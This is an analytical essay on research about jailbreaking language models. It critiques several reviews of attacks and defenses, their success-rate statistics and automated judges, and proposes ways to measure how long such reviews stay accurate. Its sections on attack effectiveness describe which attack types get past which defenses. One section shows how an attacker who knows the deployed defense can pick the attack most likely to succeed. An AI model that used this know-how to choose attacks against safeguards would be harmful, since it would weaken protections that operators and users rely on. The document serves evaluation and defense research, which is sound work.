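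According to the prompt-security SoK, the guardrail SoK tests nine guardrails against nine attacks on three models, using six sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues use these tests to ask, for example, whether guardrails that read a whole conversation do better against multi-turn attacks and whether guardrails designed for jailbreaks also stop prompt injections. They note that an early type of filter, which blocks statistically unlikely prompts, works only against attacks that add unreadable strings.

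### What the robustness SoK found

Feiyue Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released from 2023 to 2025, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They made more than 48,000 attempts, including tests of defenses. GPT-4o scored the outputs, LlamaGuard checked them, and people settled disagreements.

Success rates averaged over the attacks ranged from 17% on o1-mini to 62% on Mistral-7B. Newer models weren't reliably safer. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B also averaged about 62%, slightly above GPT-3.5-Turbo at 59%. The strongest attack, which disguises requests as harmless tasks, averaged 67%, and a multi-turn attack came second at 61%.

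They also tested five defenses on two small models. The table gives each defense's average success rate over the 13 attacks and its cost.

| Defense | What it does | DSR on Llama-3-8B | DSR on Mistral-7B | Extra tokens | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Screens prompts by the activity they cause inside a model | 92% | 88% | 298 | 3.2 |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 91% | 31% | 87 | 1.4 |
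| CircuitBreaker | Trains the model further | 77% | 71% | 0 | 0.2 |
| LlamaGuard | Screens prompts with another language model | 58% | 69% | 636 | 0.8 |
| Aligner | Rewrites the model's answers | 39% | 45% | 2,279 | 29.7 |

SelfReminder did almost as well as Hidden State Guard on Llama-3-8B with a fraction of the overhead, but it did much worse on Mistral-7B. Feiyue Xu and colleagues suggest that safety instructions help only a model that already has good safety training. A developer who read only the Llama result could easily choose the wrong defense for Mistral.

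None of the 130 defense success rates behind these averages is negative, and five are exactly zero. If the researchers had run every attack again on each defended model, chance should have given a few ineffective defenses negative rates. They may have rounded negative values up to zero, or tested the defenses only on prompts that had already worked against the undefended model. Either practice would hide cases in which a defense made a model less safe.

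Other figures in the paper are harder to explain. An attack that scrambles the order of the text has a HarmBench success rate of 26.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one table and 5% in another. In the main results, two attacks on Qwen2.5-Max succeed 0% of the time. Feiyue Xu and colleagues count one of these zeros, for the probability-based attack, as evidence that recent models are better aligned. On their second set of requests, that attack succeeded 74% of the time and the other 66%. The zeros may come from failed runs, or the second set may have suited the attacks much better. The 74% result also weakens any explanation based on access to the model, since the company behind Qwen2.5-Max has not published its parameters.

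Feiyue Xu and colleagues used the second set of requests to check whether newer models looked safe only because they had trained on requests from HarmBench, which came out in early 2024. They trained two older models on HarmBench, and the average attack success rate against those models fell by about 28 points to 32%. That was still above the 20% for two newer models, so the researchers concluded that exposure to the benchmark explains only part of the improvement.

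However, the two newer models were o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant in the study. The five models that the paper classes as newer in this check average about 40% in the main results, worse than the retrained older models. The table for this check also appears to contain a copying error. Its 13 success rates for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to its 13 for the retrained Qwen on the new requests. Two models tested on different requests would almost never match on all 13 by chance. Reviewers at a leading security conference accepted the paper with these problems, so readers still need to check the tables in a peer-reviewed SoK against each other.

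### Stability and concentration scores

Feiyue Xu and colleagues argue that a success rate alone says too little about an attack, and they add several measures. One is stability. If an attack has success rates $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K$ on $K$ different requests, the paper defines stability as their standard deviation,

$$\beta = \mathrm{std}(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K),$$

and treats a low value as good. An attack that fails every time on every request has a standard deviation of zero, so it scores as perfectly stable.

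The published scores don't follow this formula. Nearly all of them match $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of the outcomes of ten tries at a single request, where $p$ is the share of tries that succeed. The two calculations can give opposite results. If an attack always works on half of the requests and never works on the other half, the formula gives 0.5, the worst possible score, while the calculation behind the published scores gives 0, the best. If an attack works half of the time on every request, the two scores are reversed.

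Both versions give good scores to attacks that fail consistently. In the published results, an attack that breaks requests into parts has an average success rate of about 26% and a stability score of 0.12, where lower means more stable. The most successful attack in the study has a stability score of 0.44, so someone who picked attacks by stability would prefer the weaker one.

The concentration index is supposed to show whether an attack works on many models or only a few. For success rates $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_N$ on $N$ models, it is

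$$\mathrm{CIPA} = \frac{\alpha_1^2 + \cdots + \alpha_N^2}{(\alpha_1 + \cdots + \alpha_N)^2},$$

and lower values mean that success is spread more evenly. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time on each of three models has an index of $(3 \times 0.02^2)/(3 \times 0.02)^2 = 1/3$. So does one that succeeds 90% of the time on each, because dividing by the squared total removes the size of the success rates. An attack with rates of 90%, 90% and 45% scores 0.36, which counts as less general than the 2% attack even though it is far more successful on every model.

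This also affects the reported results, where an attack that averaged 58% success and one that averaged 18% both have an index of 0.16. Feiyue Xu and colleagues prevent the worst misreadings by printing average success rates beside the index, which should never be reported alone.

The study's transfer ratio can also be misleading, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still have a high ratio. The ratio divides an attack's success rate on a new model by its success rate on the model it was written for. An attack that goes from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5, while one that goes from 90% to 81% has a ratio of 0.9. The attack with the highest average ratio in the study, 2.62, succeeded on only 11% of requests after transfer.

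### When a low success rate doesn't mean a safe model

Hong and colleagues tested six hosted models and five small models that they ran themselves. Sixteen of their 20 attacks and five of their nine defenses need only black-box access, so they could use those on every model. The other methods ran only on the small models. With the no-attack and no-defense cases, this made

$$6 \times 17 \times 6 + 5 \times 21 \times 10 = 1{,}662$$

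combinations, each tested on the same 100 requests.

From a pool of 300 requests, they kept the 50 that models answered most readily without any attack and the 50 that models answered least readily. This makes the test difficult for both attacks and defenses, but the resulting percentages don't describe harmful requests in general.

Because they recorded each model's answer to the plain request as well as to the rewritten one, Hong and colleagues could separate two effects that a success rate combines. An attack can turn a safe answer into a harmful one. It can also turn a harmful answer into a safe one, which they call suppression. Therefore

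$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attack}} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{plain}} + \text{newly harmful} - \text{suppressed}.$$

Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but only 25% of the attacked ones. The attacks made about 9% of its answers newly harmful but stopped about 39% from being harmful. Reporting only the 25% attack success rate could make the model look moderately resistant, even though plain requests got harmful answers more than twice as often.

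In the four examples that Hong and colleagues publish, models often failed because they couldn't decode a request hidden in code, reversed text or character pictures. Two of the responses are empty, and in a third the model decoded a word but didn't do the task. In the fourth, the model refused outright, perhaps because the disguise itself looked suspicious. The suppression rate therefore includes some real refusals, but nobody has measured how many.

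The averages for the 16 black-box attacks, with no defense, are below.

| | Hosted models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Harmful answers under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Newly harmful, as a share of all requests | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Suppressed, as a share of all requests | 4.2% | 20.3% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that attacks caused new harm at similar rates in the two groups but suppressed far more harmful answers in the small models. Both comparisons depend on the denominator. An attack can only make an answer newly harmful if the answer was safe before, and the hosted models started with many more safe answers. The attacks turned about 23% of the initially safe answers harmful on the hosted models and 33% on the small ones. They suppressed about 41% of the initially harmful answers from the hosted models and 56% of those from the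 small models. The small models still look weaker at following disguised requests, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the overall suppression rates of 4.2% and 20.3%.

### Rankings that depend on one method

A single attack can change which of two categories appears more effective. Against small defended models, attacks in which a language model writes or refines the prompt succeeded 23.9% of the time, compared with 20.1% for attacks that split up or conceal a request. But the first category has only five attacks, with success rates of 47.5%, 20.2%, 20.0%, 16.5% and 15.5%. Excluding the template-based attack at 47.5% lowers the category's average to 18.1%, below that of the second category.

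Hong and colleagues found a similar reversal on the hosted models. The category of attacks that disguise the text of a request led by 2.3 points, but it trailed by 1.7 points when they removed one attack based on encoded text. They concluded that their data don't support a stable ranking of categories.

The conclusions in the robustness SoK are open to the same objection. Feiyue Xu and colleagues say that screening prompts is the best defense, but they tested only two defenses that do this. Hidden State Guard performed best on both models, while LlamaGuard did worse on both than CircuitBreaker, which is a different kind of defense. They also say that strategy-based attacks work best, but that category includes both the most successful and the second least successful of the 13 attacks. The multi-turn category contains only one attack.

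The same attack can rank differently depending on how the tester sets it up. Hong and colleagues tested four helper models to write an attack, and the most successful was an older chatbot model with weak refusal training. Two more capable helpers refused to write the attack in 12% and 14% of attempts. An attacker who could try all four would have succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 61% for the best one alone. The main experiment used one of the helpers that sometimes refused, so it may underrate attacks that rely on a helper.

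Results also vary by chance from run to run. In the main experiment, the template-based attack succeeded on 97% of requests for Qwen3-8B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. In three repeated runs, it averaged 93.7% for Qwen3-8B and 100% for Llama-3.1-8B, reversing their order. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of requests but not for differences between runs, so a gap of a few points is less certain than its interval implies.

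### Defenses that turn safe answers into harmful ones

Hong and colleagues also counted backfires, cases in which a model answered safely without a defense but harmfully with it. The clearest example is RPO, a defense that adds an optimized piece of safety text to the prompt. With RPO, the average attack success rate rose from 37.9% to 41.2%, a defense success rate of about −9%. RPO backfired on 17.7% of attacked requests and prevented harm on about 14.5%. It therefore changed the result for nearly a third of the requests, although the net change was only about three points.

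Some of those backfires could be side effects of the test, because attacks that search for a prompt ran again on the defended model and may have found a better prompt the second time. That can't explain why RPO made 19.5% of the answers newly harmful when there was no attack. A poor setup might explain it, since the recorded settings list a prompt format for Llama 2, which isn't among the five models tested. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this configuration than against the method.

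Hong and colleagues also measured how defenses affected harmless tasks. On the hosted models, an output filter cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of the five defenses, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 61 percentage points. An appendix contains a simpler explanation for this drop than the trade-off between safety and usefulness that they describe. By default, the filter replaces any answer that doesn't contain a refusal phrase, even if it contains no forbidden word. The list of refusal phrases includes ordinary expressions such as "is not", which helps explain how any useful answers got through. Because this filter blocks most normal answers, its results reveal little about output filtering in general.

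Another defense in the study originally detected attacks by looking for statistically unlikely prompts, but the version that Hong and colleagues tested scores the model's outputs instead. That version lowered the attack success rate by only 2.7 points, which doesn't refute the original paper's claims. PrimeGuard, which routes requests according to their apparent intent and risk, gave the best balance between stopping attacks and preserving performance. It cut the average attack success rate on the small models from 37.9% to 6.9%, but it also lowered multiple-choice accuracy by four points and scores on open-ended instructions by 10 to 12 points.

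These cases show that re-measurement may not test a method as its inventors described it, because to run many methods under the same conditions, reviewers must adapt them to one platform. Hong and colleagues record the changes and settings, so readers can at least find the differences.

### How much the judge changes the result

The largest effect in the prompt-security SoK comes from the judge. The HarmBench judge is a language model that reads a description of the harmful behavior together with the target model's output. Hong and colleagues saved outputs from one attack on Qwen3-8B, run with four different helpers, and gave them to this judge twice, once with the original harmful request as the description and once with the attacker's rewritten prompt. They also used a judge that reads only the output.

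| Helper model | HarmBench judge, rewritten prompt | HarmBench judge, original request | Judge that reads only the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The gap between the first two columns of results is 71 to 87 percentage points. Hong and colleagues think a judge shown the rewritten prompt may react to suspicious text in the prompt itself, while a judge shown the original request may miss a harmful answer to a changed version of it. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of helpers, with GPT-4o-mini first in one column and Vicuna-13B first in the other two.

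This makes it more serious that the robustness SoK is inconsistent about what the judge reads. Its formula for the success rate uses the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so someone who followed it could get almost completely different results for an attack like this one.

The choice of judge can also change whether a defense appears to work. RPO raised the attack success rate by 3.2 points according to the output-only judge, but lowered it by 2.0 points according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The HarmBench judge showed a drop of 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

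Hong and colleagues have no human labels for these outputs, so they can't show which judge is right. Feiyue Xu and colleagues did compare judges with human labels, using 300 examples labeled by three experts. A judge made of several cooperating models came closest, with an overall success rate within 0.34 points of the human one and an F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, of 0.99. LlamaGuard was off by 8.33 points and had an F1 score of 0.90, but it used about one-eighteenth as many tokens.

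Comparing a judge's overall success rate with the rate found by human reviewers is a poor test of the judge, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. Suppose people label 150 of 300 outputs as successful attacks. A judge that misses 30 of these and wrongly adds 30 others also counts 150, so the difference in rates is zero even though one in five of its verdicts is wrong. Its F1 score would reflect these errors, at 0.80.

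Feiyue Xu and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{A} - \bar{A}_e}{1 - \bar{A}_e}.$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the observed agreement and $\bar{A}_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If annotators agree 90% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.8. LlamaGuard and the multi-model judge both reached 0.80, close to the 0.84 for people. These scores are good but may not hold for outputs from attacks that heavily disguise the request, where Hong and colleagues found the largest disagreements.

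### Re-testing by machine learning researchers

Researchers outside security also re-test published methods. Hong and colleagues compare their paper with 26 earlier works, including 12 surveys, and list no tested models, attacks, defenses or judges for any of the surveys. This partly reflects how they sorted the papers, since classifying every survey with experiments as a benchmark would leave only surveys without experiments. They label the attack-versus-defense study a benchmark, while Feiyue Xu and colleagues label it a survey.

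Twelve of the 26 works have experiments, and only three of those are SoK papers. The other nine include HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), published at a machine learning conference, and *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published at a computational linguistics conference. The counts in the table come from Hong and colleagues.

| Work | Venue | Models | Attacks | Defenses | Judges |
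|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | ICML 2024 | 32 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack-versus-defense study | Findings of ACL 2024 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| JailbreakRadar | ACL 2025 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Guardrail SoK | IEEE Symposium 2026 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Robustness SoK | IEEE Symposium 2026 | 10 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Prompt-security SoK | None confirmed | 11 | 20 | 9 | 3 |

HarmBench appeared two years before the SoK papers and covers almost three times as many models as any of them. JailbreakRadar tested more attacks than either symposium paper. The attack-versus-defense study tested only three models, the same number as the guardrail SoK, but it combined attacks with defenses and compared judges two years before the symposium papers appeared.

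The machine learning papers also look at least as careful as the symposium papers. Hong and colleagues give HarmBench and JailbreakRadar at least partial credit for using the same output settings, such as temperature (which controls randomness) and length, for every model. They give neither symposium paper any credit for this, which seems too harsh for the robustness SoK, since it sets the temperature to 0.1 for all ten models.

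The SoK papers also rely on machine learning benchmarks for their tests. The robustness SoK takes its 200 main requests from HarmBench and its human-labeled examples from JailbreakBench. The prompt-security SoK takes 64 of its 100 requests from these two benchmarks and one of its judges from HarmBench. If a benchmark's requests are unrepresentative or its judge is biased, the same flaw can affect the SoK papers' results.

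The SoK papers mainly contribute more detailed analysis. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, only their own study follows each request from the plain version to the attacked and defended versions, which is how they found suppression and backfires. Wang and colleagues measure delay, memory use and wrongly blocked requests together. A machine learning benchmark that saved its outputs could add the same analysis.

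### Whether the defenses faced adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defense, defeated most of the recent defenses they tested, including many whose original papers reported almost no successful attacks.

By that standard, the tests in the prompt-security and robustness SoKs are only partly adaptive. Hong and colleagues ran each attack on the model and its defense together, so attacks that revise their prompts could respond to the defense's refusals. But many of the attacks send only one prompt, and nobody redesigned any of them for a particular defense. Feiyue Xu and colleagues describe a similar procedure, using published attacks at their original settings. Their most successful defense, Hidden State Guard, is based on the model's internal activity, and they write that such defenses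 still need tests against attackers who take that activity into account.

The guardrail SoK defines success as getting past the guardrail and the model together, and it lets the attacker keep refining the prompt. That definition would suit an adaptive test, but it doesn't require the attacker to know which guardrail is in use. The attack-versus-defense study, like the SoK papers, runs a set of attacks against a set of defenses, which alone doesn't make a test adaptive.

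An attacker who knows which defense protects Llama-3-8B could choose the most successful of the 13 published attacks against that defense. To show how much this knowledge could help, the table compares that attacker's success rate with the average over all 13 attacks, calculated from the success rates published in the robustness SoK.

| Defense on Llama-3-8B | Average over 13 attacks | Best attack for that defense |
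|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 97% |
| SelfReminder | 5% | 26% |
| Hidden State Guard | 5% | 37% |
| LlamaGuard | 17% | 48% |
| CircuitBreaker | 12% | 51% |
| Aligner | 23% | 67% |

Hidden State Guard looks nearly perfect on average, but an attacker who chose the multi-turn attack would succeed on more than a third of requests. This attacker would succeed less often against SelfReminder, even though Feiyue Xu and colleagues rank Hidden State Guard first. An attacker who designed a new attack for either defense could succeed more often, so these figures are minimum estimates of the risk from someone who knows the defense.

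## Ways to measure whether a review lasts

The success rates that an SoK paper re-measures also go out of date, so running experiments doesn't guarantee that it will outlast a survey. A review lasts if people still use it and its checkable claims are still correct after models and attacks have changed. People can use a review by citing it, borrowing its categories, writing it into a standard or running its code. They can do all of these with a review that is wrong, so use and correctness need separate measures.

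### Four signs that people still use a review

Citations are the easiest measure to collect because public indexes already count them. But a count doesn't show why a paper cited the review. Hong and colleagues, for instance, cite earlier surveys as "useful conceptual maps" of the literature and then build three taxonomies of their own. Those citations count the same as ones from papers that depend on the surveys or refute them. Authors also copy references from one another, so a well-known review can keep gaining citations from people who haven't read it.

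Finding out whether a review's categories are still in use requires reading a sample of later papers and recording which ones sort attacks in the same way, with the same definitions. Shared terms aren't enough to show this, since "black-box" and "white-box" are older than any review of jailbreaks. Reading the papers takes much more work than counting citations, and it still misses researchers who learned from a taxonomy and then changed it. Categories can also spread because they are convenient, even if two people using them would sort the same attacks differently.

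Standards bodies are a third group of users. A researcher could search the documents of an organization such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for references to a review, and check whether the organization adopted the review's definitions or only listed it. Adoption can matter a lot because companies may follow the standard without seeing the review. However, standards take a long time to write and revise, so a recent review may be missing only because it came out too late, and an old one may stay in a standard after its advice has stopped working.

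The last sign is that people still run the review's code or use its data. A researcher can check this by downloading the release, trying it on a current computer, and looking for later papers that report new results from it. Code can keep working after the models it tested have disappeared. The platform that Hong and colleagues released supports 163 models, but companies host 103 of them and could withdraw them. The saved results should last longer, because a researcher could apply a new judge to the release's 166,200 records of responses to harmful requests even if the models no longer existed. This measure is unfair to descriptive surveys, most of which have no code to run.

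### Claim survival

The fifth measure is claim survival, the share of a review's re-tested claims that later tests have not overturned:

$$\text{claim survival} = \frac{T - O}{T}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of checkable claims that later researchers re-tested, and $O$ is the number that those tests overturned. Claims that nobody re-tested are left out of both counts.

The two reviews in this table are invented.

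| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 600 | 30 |
| Checkable claims | 40 | 12 |
| Claims re-tested | 20 | 10 |
| Claims overturned | 12 | 1 |
| Claim survival | 40% | 90% |

Review A has 20 times as many citations as Review B, but most of A's re-tested claims failed. Even if all 20 of A's untested claims were true and both of B's were false, 70% of A's claims would hold, compared with 75% of B's.

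Real cases will seldom be this clear, because researchers may have re-tested only two or three of a review's claims. If both of two re-tested claims hold up, claim survival is 100%, but a review whose claims were right only half the time would get the same score in a quarter of cases. Reports of claim survival should therefore include $T$ and the total number of checkable claims. The re-tested claims also aren't a random sample, because researchers probably choose claims that are prominent or that they already doubt. A famous review is likely to attract more of these tests than an obscure one.

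A cautious author can also get a high score by claiming very little. Suppose a 2024 review reports that a defense halved the success rate of jailbreaks on one named model. Mia and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that modern models are already fairly safe without extra defenses, and that adding one may bring only marginal gains, which vary with the model and the attack. That doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which will stay true even if the defense becomes useless. If the review had claimed that the defense protects language models in general, the new finding would count against it. The general claim is riskier but more useful to a reader who has a different model. It is probably fairest to score each claim as the review worded it, and to report general claims separately from results for named models.

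### Comparing reviews at the same age

Total citations favor surveys from 2023 and 2024 over SoK papers from 2025 and 2026 because the surveys have had longer to collect them. One remedy is to count only the citations each review received in its first 12 months. The next table compares an invented survey from January 2024 with an invented SoK paper from July 2025, as they might stand at the start of October 2026.

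| | Survey, 33 months old | SoK paper, 15 months old |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 240 | 90 |
| Average per month | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Citations in the first 12 months | 50 | 70 |
| Papers on the subject in those 12 months | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of those papers that cite the review | 5.0% | 3.5% |

The survey has far more citations in total, but the SoK paper had more in its first 12 months. Dividing total citations by age doesn't show this, because the survey gained most of its citations in its second and third years, which the SoK paper hasn't reached yet.

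The last row reverses the order again. If twice as many people are writing about a subject, a review can collect more citations without being any more popular among them. This is a realistic concern because arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026. The share of papers on the subject that cite a review is therefore better for comparing years than a raw count at 12 months, although it depends on which papers the researcher includes in the subject.

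Even a fair count at 12 months measures only early attention. To learn whether a review lasts, researchers would also need to look at its second and third years, but most of the SoK papers are too recent for that.

Claim survival also needs a comparison at equal age, since older claims have had more chances to fail.

### How medical researchers measured it

Medical researchers have studied how long reviews last because doctors may base treatment on outdated ones. A systematic review uses a stated method to find all the studies on a question, and a quantitative one also combines their results in a meta-analysis. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 quantitative reviews published from 1995 to 2005. These reviews covered randomized or quasi-randomized trials of drugs, devices and procedures. For each review, the researchers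 looked for the first new evidence important enough to justify an update.

Such evidence appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews. The median time before it appeared was 5.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 7.6 years. It appeared within two years of publication for 23% of the reviews, and 7% were already out of date when published.

The result depends heavily on whether time is counted from the end of the literature search or from publication. Only 11% of the reviews needed an update within two years of the end of their search, less than half the share within two years of publication. Counting from publication sets a later cutoff, so more new evidence has had time to appear. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* covers 300 reviews indexed from 2009 to 2011 and reports a median of 8.0 months from last search to publication, with a maximum of almost four years.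 For jailbreak reviews, it makes sense to measure the age of claims from the last search and the age of citations from the day the review became public.

Shojania and colleagues also had to account for the reviews' different ages, so they used survival analysis, which counts each review only for the period in which researchers could observe it. With this method, researchers can count a recent review with no contrary evidence as current so far, without assuming it will stay current. An SoK paper from 2026 needs the same treatment.

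**When a new result overturns an old one.** The same team set out its rules in *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (2007). It placed conclusions on a five-point scale:

- definitely effective
- probably or possibly effective
- uncertain
- probably or possibly ineffective
- definitely ineffective

A move of two or more points, such as from "definitely effective" to "uncertain", counted as potentially invalidating the review. A one-point move was a major change but did not overturn the review. For numerical results, the team looked for a change in statistical significance or a change of at least 50% in effect size. For example, if a review found that a treatment reduced deaths by 30% and the updated figure was 10%, the review needed an update.

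Someone scoring a jailbreak review could use similar rules. A review's claim that a defense removes 80% of successful attacks would fail the 50% test if a later study found that the defense removes 40% or less. The later study would need to match the original model, attack settings and judge as closely as possible. Shojania and colleagues counted a single new trial as potentially invalidating a review only if the trial was at least three times as large as the previous largest trial or appeared in one of five leading general medical journals. Otherwise, they required a new meta-analysis, a practice guideline or a recent textbook.

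Under one of their rules, a review was potentially invalid if a clearly better treatment had appeared, even if everything the review said about the old treatment was still true. Claim survival doesn't account for this. A review of jailbreak defenses could keep a perfect claim survival score while recommending a filter that nobody should choose any more.

Other medical studies found much lower failure rates. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* follows 682 reviews from 2010 in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Reviewers had updated 293 of them by June 2017. Of the 204 updates that included a meta-analysis of a primary outcome, only eight (4%) changed the conclusion. According to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, earlier studies found that 3% to 9% of Cochrane updates changed the results and conclusions.

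These figures don't contradict the 57%, because a new caveat or a large change in an effect can make an update necessary without changing the conclusion. The Cochrane figure also includes 111 updates that added no new trials to the main meta-analysis, so their conclusions held partly because there was no new evidence to test them. If all eight changes came from the 60 updates that did add trials, the failure rate among those would be 13%. Claim survival excludes untested claims to avoid this problem.

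The method applies well to jailbreak reviews. Researchers can choose a group of reviews, decide in advance what would overturn a claim, and record when that happens. They could also grade whole reviews instead of only passing or failing them. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* uses four grades, from "still valid" to "out-of-date".

The median of 5.5 years does not apply to reviews of attacks on language models, because developers replace the models within months, while a drug acts on much the same human body ten years later. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years for research areas with a high rate of publication, which may be a closer match. The oldest survey in this comparison, from October 2023, is only about that old.

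The 2007 study also selected high-quality reviews of a single kind, so it provides no evidence about which format lasts longer. It found that reviews whose original trials disagreed with one another needed updates at about twice the rate of the others. This suggests that jailbreak reviews might age quickly, since published jailbreak success rates disagree a great deal, but a finding about drug trials is at most a hint here.

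### Selection and revision

Even if researchers accounted for age and found that SoK papers had higher claim survival than surveys, the format might not be the cause, because peer review removes weak papers before anyone counts them. For example, ten SoK papers and ten surveys could each have claim survival scores spread evenly from 10% to 100%, so that both groups average 55%. If a committee accepts only the best three SoK papers and all ten surveys are on arXiv, the published SoK papers will average 90% and the surveys 55%.

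Real committees can't select papers this accurately, but their selection still biases the comparison in the same direction. Weak surveys posted before arXiv's 2025 rule remain online, while a rejected SoK paper may never appear or may appear later under another title. Researchers could reduce the bias by comparing accepted SoK papers with peer-reviewed surveys, or by including SoK preprints that no venue has accepted.

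A similar mistake is to compare the best example of one kind with a typical example of the other. The guardrail SoK will look good beside a hastily written survey, as will a careful survey beside a preprint that just has "SoK" in its title. Researchers should choose the reviews by a rule, such as every review of jailbreak defenses from a given six months, before seeing any scores.

Revisions cause a different problem, because a review may change after the people citing it have read it. Hong and colleagues changed the title and contents of the prompt-security SoK between October 2025 and July 2026. A citation index might treat the two titles as separate papers and split the count. The current text covers literature collected up to May 2026, so it would be wrong to credit everything in it to the October 2025 version.

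Even the measurements vary between versions. One version gives Phi-4-instruct, a small model, an average attack success rate of 25.5%, and another gives 29.5%. That difference alone raises the average for all five small models from 36.0% to 36.8%. A person checking a quoted figure against the wrong version could mistake a correct figure for an error.

Authors who revise a review can remove a claim before anyone refutes it. This is good for readers, but it makes claim survival look better than it would for a survey that was never revised. Researchers can avoid this problem by listing the claims in one dated version and tracking them whatever later versions say. They can report separately whether the authors kept the review up to date, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of how well the original claims lasted.

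## What later work has kept from each kind of review

Later reviewers have kept many of the categories and methods from earlier reviews, but they seldom rely on the measured results. This section compares six reviews: the 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues, the Yi survey, the attack-versus-defense study, *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models*, the guardrail SoK and the robustness SoK. The robustness SoK appeared in May 2026, so the evidence about it covers only early use.

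### How later reviews cite earlier ones

Two SoK papers from 2026 show what later reviewers took from the six reviews. One is the robustness SoK, which is among the six and can cite the other five. The other is the agentic-jailbreak SoK from September.

| Earlier review | Use in the robustness SoK | Use in the agentic-jailbreak SoK |
|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | Not cited | Not in the comparison table |
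| Yi survey | A row in the comparison table | Not in the comparison table |
| Attack-versus-defense study | A row in the table, and a citation for checking judges against people | Not in the comparison table |
| *SoK: Prompt Hacking* | Not cited | Not in the comparison table |
| Guardrail SoK | Not cited | Discussed as one of the closest earlier SoKs |
| Robustness SoK | (same paper) | Discussed as one of the closest earlier SoKs |

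Feiyue Xu and colleagues cite the Yi survey only in a list. They cite the attack-versus-defense study for a method as well, possibly because it ran experiments and compared judges. Mia and colleagues describe what the guardrail and robustness SoKs cover and how they evaluate it. None of these passages relies on a success rate reported in an earlier review.

Two citing papers are a very small sample, and both are SoK papers. An SoK paper has to explain how it differs from other SoK papers, so it probably discusses them more than a survey would. Even so, Feiyue Xu and colleagues don't cite the guardrail SoK, which had been public since June 2025.

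The clearest example of reuse comes from the guardrail SoK, in which Wang and colleagues judged guardrails by security, efficiency and utility together. Mia and colleagues evaluate defenses on the same three dimensions. They write that they "introduce" their framework, but they also credit Wang and colleagues with proposing one that has these dimensions. They add a distinction between three kinds of security: refusing plain harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, and keeping every step of an agent's work safe.

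An idea can also reappear in later work without a citation, so a citation count would miss the connection. In 2023, Shayegani and colleagues separated the source of an injected text from the attacker's goal. Mia and colleagues likewise separate the "entry vector" from the objective, and their entry vectors include retrieved content, memory, tool outputs and messages between agents. They may have arrived at this distinction independently, since it is a natural way to describe an attack on an agent.

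### Shared categories and measures

The two 2026 papers sort attacks differently, but their categories for defenses are more alike. Feiyue Xu and colleagues group defenses by whether they act before the model reads the prompt, through the system prompt, during training, while the model generates its answer, or afterwards. Mia and colleagues use similar stages for defenses of the model and add categories for defenses of an agent's memory, planning, tools and communication with other agents.

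Fifteen defenses appear in both papers' tables. Twelve of them are at equivalent stages, if a safety reminder in the system prompt counts as a defense at the input. Five of the twelve are training methods, which are hard to misplace. The other three defenses are in different places:

| Defense | What it does | Robustness SoK | Agentic-jailbreak SoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Makes random changes to copies of the prompt and combines the results | After the answer | Input |
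| LlamaGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Before the prompt reaches the model | Output |
| PAT | Adds an optimized prefix to the prompt | During generation | Input |

Later work has kept the category names more consistently than the rules for assigning defenses to them. One of the two papers classes SmoothLLM as an input defense and LlamaGuard as an output defense, and the other does the reverse. Both placements are reasonable, because SmoothLLM works on both the prompt and the answers, and LlamaGuard can screen either. But adding up the input defenses from the two papers would combine counts of different things.

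Papers also use the same name for different measures. In the robustness SoK, the defense success rate is the share of otherwise successful attacks that a defense stops. Mia and colleagues use the name for the share of harmful requests that fail. If a defense cuts attack success from 34% to 5.1%, its defense success rate is 85% by the first definition and 94.9% by the second. Without the defense, the same model would score 0% and 66%.

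Code and data are the fourth sign of use. Mia and colleagues built their own test framework with LangGraph, a software library for agents, and took their test requests from three public benchmarks. Machine learning researchers introduced these benchmarks in papers that present new tests, not in surveys or SoK papers. The robustness SoK also depends on such benchmarks, so they have been reused more here than either kind of review.

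### Re-testing defenses in an AI agent

The agentic-jailbreak SoK comes closest to testing whether earlier claims still hold. In it, Mia and colleagues ask which established findings about jailbreaks remain valid for modern models and agents. They don't answer claim by claim, but readers can compare their results with earlier conclusions.

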